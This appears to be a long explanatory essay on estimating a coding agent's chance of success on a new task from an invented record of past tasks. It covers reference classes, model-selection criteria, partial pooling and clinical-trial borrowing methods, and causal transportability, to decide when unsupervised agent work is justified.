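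METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, it would have passed all six runs or failed all six on about 3% of them (2 in 64). It actually did so on two-thirds of them, so most of the variation within this class came from differences between tasks. Even after six successes in a row, a seventh isn't certain. The rule of succession puts its probability at 7/8, or about 88%.

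If we pick one of these tasks at random and run the agent once, it should still succeed about half the time. But that one run is strong evidence about that particular task. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent's chance of success is 100% on a third of the tasks, 0% on a third and 50% on the rest. After one success, the chance that a second attempt at the same task succeeds rises from 50% to 83%. If we already knew these proportions, a success on a different task from the class would not change the estimate.

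The eight migrations without tests could be split in a similar way. The agent might always succeed on four of them and always fail on the other four, or it might have an even chance on each. The invented record contains only one attempt at each, so it isn't enough to tell which is true. Unlike an insurer with John Smith, a software team can copy the unfamiliar project and run the agent on the same migration several times. Those runs would form a class of one task with several results. The team would still need a way to check each result, which is harder without tests, and the copy would have to closely resemble the real database.

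### Can the evidence leave more than one answer?

Suppose two managers both know the invented record and neither can rerun the migration. One counts all 50 migrations and estimates a 69% chance of success. The other counts only the eight without tests and estimates 50%. Some philosophers who write about trust argue that both managers may be rational. They say evidence can give good reasons for using either class without favouring one, and that nobody is rationally required to choose an answer the evidence doesn't favour. On this view, even one person at one time could rationally adopt either estimate and the degree of trust that goes with it.

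The evidence can still exclude some classes. Here it excludes the whole record, because the agent fails at migrations far more often than at bug fixes. Where several classes remain, one objection is that the manager should suspend judgement. Defenders of the argument reply that scientists often have several respectable ways of analysing the same data, which give definite but conflicting results, and that much good science would be irrational if scientists had to suspend judgement in such cases. Another objection is that the manager should average the two estimates. Defenders reply that an average needs weights, and the evidence may not determine those either. This second reply is weaker than it seems, because weights can be estimated from the results themselves, although the methods for doing this need more than two or three classes to work well.

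Cheng more directly challenges the idea that the evidence favours neither class. He is a legal scholar concerned that opposing lawyers can each choose a class that suits their client. He compares choosing a class to fitting a curve through points on a graph. A class that is too narrow is like a curve with too many bends, which follows random noise and predicts new points badly. A class that is too broad is like a straight line through points that lie on a curve. A court could use statisticians' formulas for balancing fit against complexity to decide which side's class is better.

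Two common formulas are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Each adds a penalty for every estimated success rate to −2 times the logarithm of the probability that the fitted rates give to the record. The penalty per rate is 2 for AIC and the logarithm of the number of results for BIC, which is about 5.3 for 200 tasks. Lower scores are better. The formulas give these scores for the invented record.

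| Separate success rates for | AIC | BIC | Estimate for the new migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 123.0 | 126.3 | 91% |
| Bug fixes and migrations | 94.5 | 101.1 | 69% |
| Bug fixes, migrations with tests and migrations without | 94.8 | 104.7 | 50% |

The single rate for all tasks scores much worse on both formulas, so a manager can't defend the 91% as just another permissible choice. The other two classes are much closer. Keeping the migrations together scores better than splitting them by only 0.3 on AIC, which is negligible, and by 3.6 on BIC. A Bayesian comparison that starts every rate from the flat curve comes out almost exactly even. Cheng's method therefore doesn't settle whether to split the migrations, which is the part of the disagreement that matters most to our two managers.

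The formulas can also contradict each other. If one more of the eight migrations without tests had failed and one more of the other 42 had succeeded, AIC would have favoured separating the two groups and BIC would not. *Objectivity and Underdetermination in Statistical Model Selection* argues that the choice between such methods depends partly on whether someone thinks the true process is among the candidates. Data often can't settle that, so scientists fall back on general beliefs about how simple nature is. Franklin, too, considers Cheng's approach workable but only one of several respectable options. Cheng claims only that the formulas can compare the classes people propose, not that they can find the best one. The formulas also can't assess a feature that nobody recorded, such as whether a project was new to the agent.

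More results would help, and Roth and Tolbert show how. Take two rules for predicting outcomes, such as the two managers' estimates, and look only at the cases where one gives a much higher probability than the other. They can't both be right about the average success rate in that group, so the results will show that at least one is wrong, and correcting it makes its predictions more accurate. Repeating this eventually produces two rules whose predictions rarely differ by much. The managers disagree about migrations without tests, where one expects 69% to succeed and the other 50%. With about 70 more of these migrations, they could tell which estimate is closer, with about a 5% chance of error either way. But the agent received only eight in its first 200 tasks. At that pace, getting 70 more would take about 1,750 tasks, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

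Roth and Tolbert don't claim to have solved the problem for a single case. In their example, a rough calculation shows that it could take up to 34,000 results to bring two fairly accurate rules within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases. Migrations without tests make up only 4% of the invented record, so two rules could meet this standard and still disagree completely about the one task the managers have to decide on.

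So the argument for several permissible degrees of trust holds for small records, though further results can always overturn it. Its defenders suggest that in the meantime, practical considerations such as the value of a relationship or the harm from misplaced trust may decide between the surviving estimates. This advice suits trust in friends better than trust in agents, because the harm from an agent's failure already helps to set the manager's trust threshold, which is the probability of success above which unsupervised work is worth the risk. A manager who also picks the lower estimate because a failure would be harmful has counted that harm twice. The two managers' disagreement doesn't affect the decision at a threshold of 90%, because both estimates are too low, but at 60% they would make opposite decisions.

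## How much should results on partly similar tasks count?

The two managers who estimated 69% and 50% for the migration without tests counted each past task either fully or not at all. But a migration with tests is still a migration, so it seems reasonable to give it partial weight.

A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, calls these two approaches complete pooling and no pooling. Partial pooling lies between them and uses the results to estimate how similar the classes are.

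### Success rates drawn from a common distribution

The usual tool for partial pooling is a hierarchical model. Each class has its own success rate, and these rates are draws from one distribution that covers all the classes. Suppose this is a Beta distribution with mean *m*, written Beta(Mm, M(1 − m)). After *s* successes in *n* tasks of one class, the estimate for that class is

(s + Mm) / (n + M)

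The number *M* has the same effect as adding *M* tasks with success rate *m*. For the invented record, we can use the success rate on migrations with tests as *m*, which is 31/42, or about 74%. If *M* is 10, we add ten tasks and 7.4 successes to the results from the eight migrations without tests, and the estimate is 11.4/18, or about 63%. If *M* is 100, the estimate is 77.8/108, or about 72%.

The right weight depends on how much success rates vary between classes. The standard deviation of the common distribution is √(m(1 − m)/(M + 1)), which is 13 percentage points for a weight of 10 and 4 points for a weight of 100. A manager who borrows with a weight of 100 therefore assumes that tests, or any other difference between kinds of migration, rarely change the success rate by more than a few points.

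The 72% is too high, since combining all 50 migrations gives only 35/50, or 70%. The calculation treats the 74% as exact, although it comes from 42 tasks, and a weight of 100 counts each of those tasks more than twice. A full hierarchical model also estimates *m* from both classes, so its answer would approach about 70% as *M* grew.

As the agent attempts more tasks in a class, its results there eventually outweigh those borrowed from similar classes. If the agent had attempted 80 migrations without tests and succeeded on 40, its estimated success rate would be 53% with a weight of 10 on the borrowed results and 63% with a weight of 100.

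Partial pooling often works well on AI systems. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato and Akpinar (2024) estimated language models' accuracy on topics with few questions. They combined a model's results on each topic with a prediction from its results on other topics, and the combination had a smaller average squared error than either alone. In *HSPR*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for agents on four sets of software tasks from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. They grouped tasks on which past agents had exactly the same pattern of successes and failures, and treated the new agent's success rate on each group as uncertain. After they ran the new agent on a tenth of the tasks, their estimates of its overall score were off by 0.7 to 2.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 to 6.6 points for the plain success rate on a random tenth.

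Some of that improvement came from choosing informative tasks to run, but the errors also grew when Chen and colleagues removed the uncertainty about group rates. They set the strength of pooling by testing different values on past agents, and a software team with records for several agents could do the same. However, Chen and colleagues were estimating an average over hundreds of tasks, where errors in different groups can cancel out, while the managers need the rate for one small class.

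### Discounting old results

People who run clinical trials have worked on this problem for decades, because they often have a few patients of the kind they care about and many who are somewhat different. One of their methods, the power prior, explicitly discounts older data. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* defines it as the likelihood of the old data raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1, multiplied by the researchers' prior before they saw those data. When *a* is 0, the old data have no effect, and when it is 1, they count as much as new data. According to the paper, going above 1 makes little sense, because an old result would then get more weight than a new one.

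For successes and failures the calculation is easy. As *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows, the old successes and the old failures are each multiplied by *a* and added to the two numbers of a Beta distribution. Starting from the flat curve, the estimate for a migration without tests is

(5 + 31a) / (10 + 42a)

| Value of each migration with tests | Tasks borrowed | Estimate |
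|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 4.2 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 62% |
| 0.50 | 21 | 66% |
| 1 | 42 | 69% |

The same paper warns that it can be difficult to get a value of *a* from experts. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes two alternatives. Researchers can give *a* its own prior and update it with the data, or repeat the analysis with several fixed values to see whether the conclusion changes.

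Repeating the analysis suits the managers because they need a decision more than a number. At a trust threshold of 70% or higher, no permitted discount would let them hand over the migration. At 60%, the estimate passes the threshold once *a* exceeds about 0.17, so instead of agreeing on a precise discount, they only have to decide whether a migration with tests should count for more than about a sixth as much as one without them.

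### Shared or separate?

Discounting results on partly similar tasks is a compromise that sometimes neither side of an argument believes in. For example, one manager may think tests make no difference to this agent, while another thinks they make a large difference. A mixture model keeps both possibilities and gives each a probability.

Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015) worried that ordinary hierarchical models pull estimates for unusual groups of patients too far towards the rest. In *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, they proposed the exchangeability–nonexchangeability mixture, or EXNEX, which gives each group some probability of belonging to a common distribution. If a group belongs, its estimate draws on the other groups' results, and if not, it is estimated separately.

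We can work out a simplified version by hand, in which classes that belong together have exactly the same success rate. If all 50 migrations share one rate, and every value of it is equally plausible at first, the probability of the results is

35! 15! / 51!

If the two classes have separate rates, each starting from a flat curve, the probability is

(31! 11! / 43!) × (4! 4! / 9!)

The first number is about 1.01 times the second because two effects almost cancel. The 24-point gap between the observed rates, 74% and 50%, is evidence against a shared rate. But if the rates were separate, many other results would have been possible, including much wider gaps, which makes these particular results less probable.

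If the managers start with even odds, the probability of a shared rate moves from 50% to 50.3%. The estimate is then 0.503 × 69.2% + 0.497 × 50%, or about 60%. The nearly equal weights come almost entirely from the managers' starting assumption, so they are not evidence that the classes are half alike. If the managers had begun 80% sure of a shared rate, the estimate would have been 65%, and if they had begun 20% sure, it would have been 54%. In both cases, the record would have changed their confidence by less than one percentage point.

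More results would only slowly clarify whether the success rates differ. With 40 successes in 80 migrations without tests, instead of four in eight, the evidence would favour separate rates by nearly 6 to 1. But the question would hardly matter by then, because 80 results would give a good estimate without borrowing from similar tasks.

The same difficulty arises in real trials. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues re-analysed a trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (2023). A basket trial tests one drug on patients who have the same mutation but different cancers, and each cancer is a "basket". Of the 20 patients with lung cancer, 40% responded, while none of the ten with colorectal cancer did. The researchers fitted EXNEX with a 50% prior probability that each basket belonged with the others. The fitted probabilities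 ranged from 36% to 50%, and the colorectal basket, where nobody had responded, was the one that stayed at 50%.

### Deciding source by source

In an ordinary hierarchical model, a single number for the variation between classes controls all the borrowing, which can have odd effects. In the invented record, the success rates on the two kinds of migration differ by 24 points. Subtracting the part that chance would explain leaves a standard deviation of about 10 points between classes, which corresponds to a weight of about 18 tasks. With the centre kept at 74%, the estimate for migrations without tests is 66%. Adding the 150 bug fixes as a third class, with their 98% success rate, raises the standard deviation to about 21 points, which lowers the weight to about 3 tasks and the estimate to 57%. The manager becomes more pessimistic about migrations because the agent's success at bug fixes is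 evidence that classes differ a lot in general.

Multisource exchangeability models, which biostatisticians introduced in 2018, avoid this by considering each of the other classes separately. They assume that each one either has the same rate as the class of interest or is unrelated to it. With two other classes there are four possible combinations, and with ten there are 1,024. The model calculates an estimate under each combination and averages the estimates, giving more weight to combinations that fit the results better.

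For the migrations without tests, we can borrow from the migrations with tests, the bug fixes, both, or neither. If we start with flat curves and give these four combinations equal probability, we get the following results.

| Borrow from | Probability after the results | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.7% | 50% |
| Migrations with tests | 50.2% | 69% |
| Bug fixes | 0.04% | 95% |
| Both | about 0.0001% | 91% |

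The average is again about 60%. The bug fixes now have almost no influence, which is what most people would want, and nobody had to exclude them in advance. But the model is no better than the simple mixture for deciding about tests.

*Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (2019) describes software that reports the probability that any two baskets are exchangeable. These probabilities are useful, but readers should also know what they were before the trial. For example, in one trial of low-nicotine cigarettes, two defensible priors gave the same extra group of smokers weights of 14% and 79%.

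### How often borrowing misleads

If an agent does well on most classes of task but badly on one with few results, borrowing from the other classes raises the estimate for the bad one, possibly above the trust threshold. The corresponding mistake in a basket trial is to declare a drug effective for a cancer it doesn't work on. Statisticians have measured how often this happens in simulations, where they know the true rates.

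Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, simulated trials with four groups of up to 30 patients each. A response rate of 20% counted as ineffective. They set each method's cut-off so that, if the drug was ineffective in every group, each group had a 10% chance of a false positive. They then raised the response rate to 45% in three groups and left the fourth at 20%. The drug was wrongly declared effective in the fourth group in about 10% of trials when the groups were analysed separately, and in 55% when they were analysed with an ordinary hierarchical model.

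A small bias can cause such errors. When the drug worked in two of the four groups, the hierarchical model overestimated the response rate in the other two by only about five points. Yet each of those two passed in about 40% of trials, because their true rate was exactly at the boundary. When two groups had a true rate of 15% and the other two 35%, each of the 15% groups passed in about 14% of trials. For an agent, this suggests that borrowing is most dangerous when a class's true success rate is just below the trust threshold. If the rate is far below, overestimating it by a few points won't change the decision.

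Mixture models such as EXNEX do better. Daniells and colleagues simulated five baskets of 13 patients, again with a nominal error of 10%. When the drug worked in two, three or four baskets, the hierarchical model wrongly passed an ineffective one in 22% to 42% of trials. EXNEX had an error rate of 16% when the drug worked in four baskets. That rate rose to 28% when basket sizes ranged from 7 to 20 patients, as in the real trial, and an agent's attempts are usually spread far more unevenly across tasks.

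Borrowing can also make a real success harder to detect. In *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024), two new baskets joined a trial and borrowed information from each other, although the drug worked in only one. Borrowing lowered the chance of detecting the effect in that basket from 66% to 60% and raised the error rate in the other to about 12%.

These scenarios include a group that doesn't fit, so they would be a poor guide if such groups were rare. When the drug worked equally well in all four of Chu and Yuan's groups, at a response rate of 35%, the hierarchical model detected the effect in each group in about 97% of trials, compared with 72% for separate analyses. Daniells and colleagues also ran simulations in which they drew the true rates at random. Separate analyses reached the right conclusion about all five baskets 58% of the time, compared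 with 63% for the hierarchical model and 64% for EXNEX. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from real late-stage trials that borrowing can improve predictions for subgroups.

Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, defend borrowing partly on these grounds. They argue that someone who chooses a model that borrows believes the groups are probably alike, and should therefore care more about how the model performs when they are. This is fair if the belief has some basis. But a manager asks about a migration without tests because it might be the exception, and a method that is right about more classes on average can still be wrong more often about that class.

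### Too few classes to learn from

The record usually isn't enough to determine how much to borrow, as Chu and Yuan explain. Borrowing depends on the variation between groups, and each group provides only one observation of that variation, however many patients it contains. In their simulations, the estimated variance (on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of successes over failures) was 0.07 when all four groups responded equally. It rose only to 0.49 when one group didn't respond, which was too little to prevent the 55% error rate.

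Two kinds of migration give us only one difference from which to estimate how much success rates vary between classes. Using a normal approximation, the invented results are only about 1.02 times as probable if classes vary by 13 points as if they vary by 4, the spreads behind the weights of 10 and 100. Even if the managers knew both success rates exactly, a single gap of 24 points could come from classes that typically vary by 10 points or by 40. They would need records from more classes, such as migrations with partial tests or in other database systems, or from other agents on the same two classes.

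Chu and Yuan's remedy is to calculate the variance instead of estimating it, using a measure of how different the groups look and a formula fixed before the trial. This cut the 55% error rate to 12%. When the differences were moderate, with response rates of 30% in three groups and 20% in one, the error rate was still 20%. Daniells and colleagues modified EXNEX to exclude any basket whose response rate is too far from all the others. The strictest version kept error rates close to 10%, but it hardly borrowed at all when the baskets differed in size, because it required two baskets to have identical response rates. That is rarely possible with, say, seven patients in one and ten in the other.

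One could also treat the prior as uncertain. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines partial pooling across related kinds of question with imprecise probability, which uses a range of priors instead of one. In the simple mixture above, varying the prior probability of a shared rate from 20% to 80% would give a range of 54–65% for the new migration. With a threshold of 60%, the managers' decision would depend on how likely they thought a shared rate was, which they couldn't check against the record.

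### Are the classes themselves exchangeable?

With partial pooling, a manager no longer has to assume that a migration with tests is exchangeable with one without. But the hierarchical model still assumes that the classes are exchangeable with one another, which means that swapping the labels "with tests" and "without tests" before seeing any results wouldn't change the manager's expectations. Zhou and Ji consider this reasonable when nobody has prior information that the treatment is more likely to work in some groups than in others. But most engineers would expect an agent to do worse without tests, because running tests lets it find and fix its own mistakes.

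The judgement that de Finetti described therefore now applies to classes of tasks rather than to individual tasks, and it still has to be justified. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, an article about the American drug regulator, says that companies that borrow data across populations should justify the assumption of exchangeability, including on biological grounds, and show how their results change with the amount of borrowing.

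Sometimes the grounds for pooling results are strong. Zhou and Ji describe a trial of the drug larotrectinib in which 55 patients with 12 kinds of cancer were analysed as one group. 75% responded, and the regulator approved the drug across cancer types. Pooling was reasonable because the mutation that the drug targets causes the cancer wherever in the body it occurs. Vemurafenib also targets a shared mutation, but sharing that mutation was not enough to predict that patients with lung cancer and those with colorectal cancer would respond alike.

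A manager who expects the lack of tests to matter can still borrow from results on migrations with tests, by assuming that the agent's gap from other agents is similar on both kinds of task. Zhou and Ji describe models that borrow each group's improvement over a reference rate, such as the response to standard treatment, instead of the response rate itself. Suppose other agents succeed on 80% of migrations with tests and 60% of those without. On the log-odds scale, the agent in the invented record is 0.35 below the others on migrations with tests. If it is equally far below them on migrations without tests, its expected success rate there is about 51%. Using this as the centre instead of 74%, with the same weight of 10 tasks, changes the estimate from 63% to 51%.

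## Which differences between tasks can be corrected for?

Partial pooling estimates how much two classes of task differ, but it doesn't use the reason they differ, which we sometimes know. Suppose the managers' company takes on a new customer whose projects all need migrations. Only 20% of these projects have tests, compared with 84% of the migrations in the invented record. If nothing else about the migrations has changed, we can recalculate the success rate for the new mix of projects with and without tests instead of choosing a discount. *External Validity* (Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, 2014) explains when a correction like this is valid. Its method starts with a graph of what affects what.

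### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each node's value depends on the nodes with arrows into it and on background factors outside the graph. The simplest graph for the migrations is

tests → success

A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out any direct effect, while an arrow allows for an effect that may turn out to be zero. Leaving out a common cause is also a claim, so anyone who uses this graph is claiming that nothing affects both whether a project has tests and whether the agent succeeds. That is doubtful, since a careful team may write tests and also keep its database tidy. To allow for this, we would add a node for the team's care, with arrows to both tests and success.

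The extra node matters if someone plans to change something. Pearl and Bareinboim write do(x) for an intervention that sets x to a chosen value. In the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into x, because x's usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves everything else unchanged. P(success | tests) is the success rate in projects that already have tests, 74% in the record. P(success | do(tests)) is the rate we would see if someone added tests to every project. If care explains part of the 24-point gap between projects with and without tests, adding tests to a neglected project will raise its chance of success by less than 24 points.

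Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one reveals nothing more about the other. The graph implies this if every path between the two is blocked, whichever way the arrows point. If a path runs through a middle node *b*, as in a → b → c, or if *b* is a common cause, as in a ← b → c, knowing *b* blocks it. If two arrows meet at *b*, as in a → b ← c, the path is blocked until we learn *b* or something that *b* affects. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one coin landed tails, a head on one means a tail on the other.

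These rules also give a causal answer to Simpson's paradox. In the earlier example, agent A did better than agent B on both easy and hard tasks but worse overall. Lindley and Novick had shown that either the split table or the combined one can be the right choice for the same numbers, and they explained the choice without mentioning causes. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains the choice with the back-door criterion. The effect of choosing an agent runs along arrows from the agent to success. A path that begins with an arrow into the agent is a back door, and any association along it is spurious. We should split the table by a third quantity if that closes every open back door and the agent does not affect the quantity.

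If each task's difficulty is settled before anyone assigns it, there is a back door:

agent ← difficulty → success

Splitting by difficulty closes the back door, and A is the better choice. If the columns instead show the size of the agent's change, the arrows run agent → size → success. There is then no back door to close, so the overall rates are the right ones to compare.

This might suggest splitting by anything settled before the agent starts work, but Pearl gives a graph in which that would be a mistake. Suppose one team always uses agent A and marks most of its tasks as urgent. Other teams use agent B and mark a task as urgent mainly when the code is badly tangled, which also makes the agent more likely to fail. The path is

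agent ← team → urgent ← tangled code → success

Two arrows meet at the urgent label, so the path through it is blocked until someone splits the table by that label. After the split, B's urgent tasks will involve tangled code more often than the other agent's, and B will look worse than it is. The overall comparison is correct, and splitting by the label biases it even though people attached the labels before either agent began.

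Pearl also describes a graph in which you can split the data by five quantities in turn, and each successive split can reverse the comparison. The correct answer alternates between the finer and the coarser table. So a colleague who suspects that one more split would reverse the result may be right, and you can't tell whether to make that split without knowing the causes.

A similar reversal can appear between two populations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), a larger share of people with known Covid-19 cases died in Italy than in China early in the pandemic, although the share was larger in China within every age group. The two countries' patients must have differed in age, and anyone who applied China's overall rate to Italy would have needed to correct for that difference.

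### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

A selection diagram represents two settings in one graph. We start with the causal graph that both settings share. We then add a node, called S, with an arrow to each quantity whose mechanism may differ between them. A mechanism differs if the quantity depends on its causes in a different way, or if the background factors that affect it have different distributions. The S-nodes cover differences between the settings themselves, while bias in which tasks entered the record is a separate problem. For the new customer, the diagram is

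S → tests → success

Here S stands for whatever makes tests rarer in the customer's projects. The most important assumption in the diagram is that no S-node points to success. It means that the agent succeeds as often in new projects with tests as in old projects with tests, and likewise for projects without tests. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, compare a missing S-node to a missing arrow in an ordinary causal graph, because each is a substantive claim. Someone unwilling to make any such claim would have to point an S-node at every quantity, and could then learn nothing about the new projects from the old ones.

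With a star for the new setting and *z* for whether a project has tests, the laws of probability give

P*(success) = Σ P*(success | z) P*(z), summing over the values of z.

This is always true, but we don't know P*(success | z) because the agent has not attempted any of the customer's migrations. If success is independent of S given *z*, we can use the rate from the record instead:

P*(success) = Σ P(success | z) P*(z)

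This is the transport formula. In the diagram, the only path from S to success runs through tests, so conditioning on *z* blocks it and the condition holds. The condition also amounts to a judgement of partial exchangeability, meaning that an old migration and a new one are interchangeable if both projects have tests or neither does.

For the invented record, the formula gives

(20% × 31/42) + (80% × 4/8) = 14.8% + 40%, or about 55%.

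The uncorrected rate for all 50 migrations is 70%. To correct it, the company only has to count how many of the customer's projects have tests, without running the agent on any of them. The formula adds nothing for the single migration that the two managers argued about. That project has no tests, so the estimate is the 50% success rate of the eight migrations without tests.

Pearl and Bareinboim mostly discuss the effects of treatments. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. They weight the effect in each age group by New York's age distribution. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) study the case closest to an agent's in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. They ask how accurate a fixed model, such as one that predicts patients' risks, will be in a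 new population whose characteristics are known but whose outcomes are not. They call any characteristic with which the model's errors vary a "prediction error modifier". If such a characteristic is distributed differently in the new population, the old accuracy figure may be too high or too low. For this agent, the presence of tests may be such a characteristic.

Steingrimsson and colleagues also write the formula as a weighted average of the old results. The weight on each result is its kind's share of the new population divided by that kind's share of the old one. In the invented record, a migration with tests counts as 0.20/0.84, or about a quarter of a task, and a migration without tests counts as 0.80/0.16, or five tasks. The estimate is again 55%, but the eight migrations without tests now carry 80% of the weight, so it is about as precise as an estimate from 12 equally weighted tasks,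 with a 95% range of roughly 31–78%.

Large weights can make estimates unstable even when every assumption holds. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 programmers who review code with or without AI. The AI helped inexperienced reviewers most, and the experiment's 175 or so participants were mostly inexperienced, so a simple comparison greatly overstated the average benefit. Both reweighting and averaging the predictions of a model fitted to each group gave estimates centred near the true value, but the reweighted estimates varied much more between runs of the simulation.

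### Three differences that reweighting can't fix

The new customer might define success differently. Suppose the record counts a migration as successful if no data are lost, while the customer counts it as successful only if a maintainer approves the change. An S-node then points directly at success, and nothing in the record shows how often the agent will meet the new standard, with or without tests. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the rates themselves may be wrong under the customer's definition.

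Sometimes it helps to divide the outcome into two steps:

tests → migration works → maintainer approves

The S-node now points at approval, and the company may be able to study approval separately. Suppose the customer's maintainers have approved 80% of human developers' working migrations and 10% of their faulty ones. If they judge the agent's work the same way, they will approve about 48% of its migrations (55% × 80% + 45% × 10%). This requires a new assumption about the maintainers, but somebody could check it.

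The same problem arises when a language model grades agents. Evaluators often measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct every agent's score. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognized 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18–48% among the longest. Error rates measured on an agent that works in a few steps may therefore be badly wrong for one that takes many. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting every score with the same error rates shifted one agent's success rate by almost 25 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. When people graded a random sample of the runs, the largest bias fell below 0.3 points.

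Lack of overlap is a different problem. Suppose 30% of the customer's projects use a database system that none of the 50 migrations involved. To apply the transport formula, we would need the agent's success rate on that system, which the record doesn't contain. Steingrimsson and colleagues therefore require that every combination of characteristics in the new population can also occur in the old one. Frattini and colleagues add that no statistical method can recover an effect in a group that had no chance of entering the data. A regression could still produce a number for the new system, but only by assuming that the new system resembles the old ones.

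This requirement conflicts with the independence condition. Recording more characteristics makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing, but leaves fewer results for each combination of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations, so a record of 200 tasks must miss most of them. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five graded successes and five graded failures in each group. With 600 graded runs, the qualifying groups covered only 21% of the runs to be assessed. With 4,800, they covered 80%. Reichenbach's advice to narrow a class only as far as reliable statistics allow involves the same compromise.

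An unmeasured cause of success may also differ between the settings. One of the managers suspected that the agent does worse in unfamiliar projects, and every project from a new customer is unfamiliar. The diagram then has a second path,

S → familiarity → success

and knowing about tests doesn't block it. Suppose the eight migrations without tests took place in four familiar projects, where three succeeded, and four unfamiliar ones, where one did. Nobody recorded which were which, so the manager sees only the average of 50%. The relevant rate for the new customer would be 25%, and even if familiarity made no difference in projects with tests, the overall estimate would fall from 55% to about 35%. If someone had recorded familiarity, it could have been part of *z*.

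Researchers can also measure the wrong thing. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers in Los Angeles and New York record people's language skills, which depend on age but don't affect how a treatment works. Suppose the two cities differ in language skills. If this is only because New Yorkers acquire these skills at a younger age, and the cities have the same age distribution, the average effect is the same in both cities, and reweighting by language skills would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the effect may well differ. Because nobody measured age, the data can look the same in both cases.

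Tests could be a similar stand-in for careful maintenance. Suppose this agent never runs a project's tests, and its success rate is higher on projects with tests only because those projects are carefully maintained. If the new customer is just as careful but keeps its tests somewhere else, the right estimate is the uncorrected 70%, not the corrected 55%. If the customer is less careful, the success rates with and without tests may both change, so both estimates may be wrong. The choice between 70% and 55% depends on why tests are rare in the new projects, and counting the tests doesn't show why.

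We can check for lack of overlap by comparing the characteristics of old and new projects, although this gets harder as the number of characteristics grows. The independence condition is harder to check. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) calls it "uncertain, and even controversial" in many applications, because nobody can test it without outcomes from the new population. A manager can still calculate how wrong the condition would have to be to change a decision. With a trust threshold of 50%, the corrected estimate of 55% is high enough unless the agent's success rate in the customer's projects without tests is more than 6 points below the rate in the record.

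### Deciding harder cases

In more complicated diagrams, it may not be obvious whether a correction exists. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting probabilities that involve interventions, and each applies only when a particular independence holds in the graph. The first lets us drop an observation that is irrelevant given everything else we know. The second lets us treat an intervention as an ordinary observation when no open back door connects it to the outcome. The third lets us drop an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

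Suppose a project has no tests, and engineers can ask the agent to write some before a migration. Let *x* be the request, *z* whether the agent produces working tests, and *y* whether the migration succeeds. In the old projects, the company chose at random whether to make the request. When asked, the agent produced working tests 80% of the time. Migrations then succeeded 75% of the time with working tests and 45% without them, so 69% succeeded overall. The new customer's code is harder to test, so an S-node points to *z*. Nobody has tried migrations there, but the customer's engineers have sometimes asked the agent for tests, and according to their logs it produced working ones only 30% of the time.

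We want P*(y | do(x)), the success rate if the company always makes the request. We can write this as P(y | do(x), s), where *s* means that we are in the new setting. Dividing it by the values of *z* gives

P(y | do(x), s) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s) P(z | do(x), s)

If the customer's projects differ only in how often the request produces working tests, the first rule lets us drop *s* from the first factor. If nothing affects both the engineers' decision to ask and whether the tests work, the second rule lets us replace do(x) with *x* in the second factor:

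P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The first factor comes from the experiment in the old projects and the second from the new customer's logs. The answer is (30% × 75%) + (70% × 45%), or 54%. In general, a derivation succeeds when no term contains both *s* and an intervention. We can then estimate the terms with interventions from experiments in the old setting, and the terms with *s* by observing the new one.

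Both steps could fail. If the customer's engineers ask for tests only when the code looks easy to test, the 30% is too high for a policy of always asking. If tangled code both prevents working tests and makes migrations fail, we can't drop *s* either. Arrows from S and from tangled code then meet at *z*, so knowing *z* opens a path between them. Because working tests are rare in the new projects, they would be a sign of unusually clean code, and the 75% might be too low for those projects.

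Sometimes no formula exists, as Bareinboim and Pearl prove for the smallest such diagram, in which *x* affects *y*, a hidden factor affects both, and an S-node points to *y*. Their proof uses two models that agree on all the available data but disagree about the answer. For example, suppose agents work on two equally common types of project, which engineers can tell apart but the logs don't record. Engineers always ask for tests in one type and never in the other. In both models, a migration in the old projects succeeds only if the engineer does the opposite of this habit, which is odd but possible. In the new projects, migrations succeed only if the engineer follows the habit in one model, and always succeed in the other.

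Bareinboim and Pearl's two models predict the same results for every experiment in the old projects. They also predict the same logs for the new projects, where every migration succeeds because engineers always follow their habit. But if the company decided to request tests in every new project, half of the migrations would succeed under one model and all of them under the other. No analysis of the existing data could determine which model is right.

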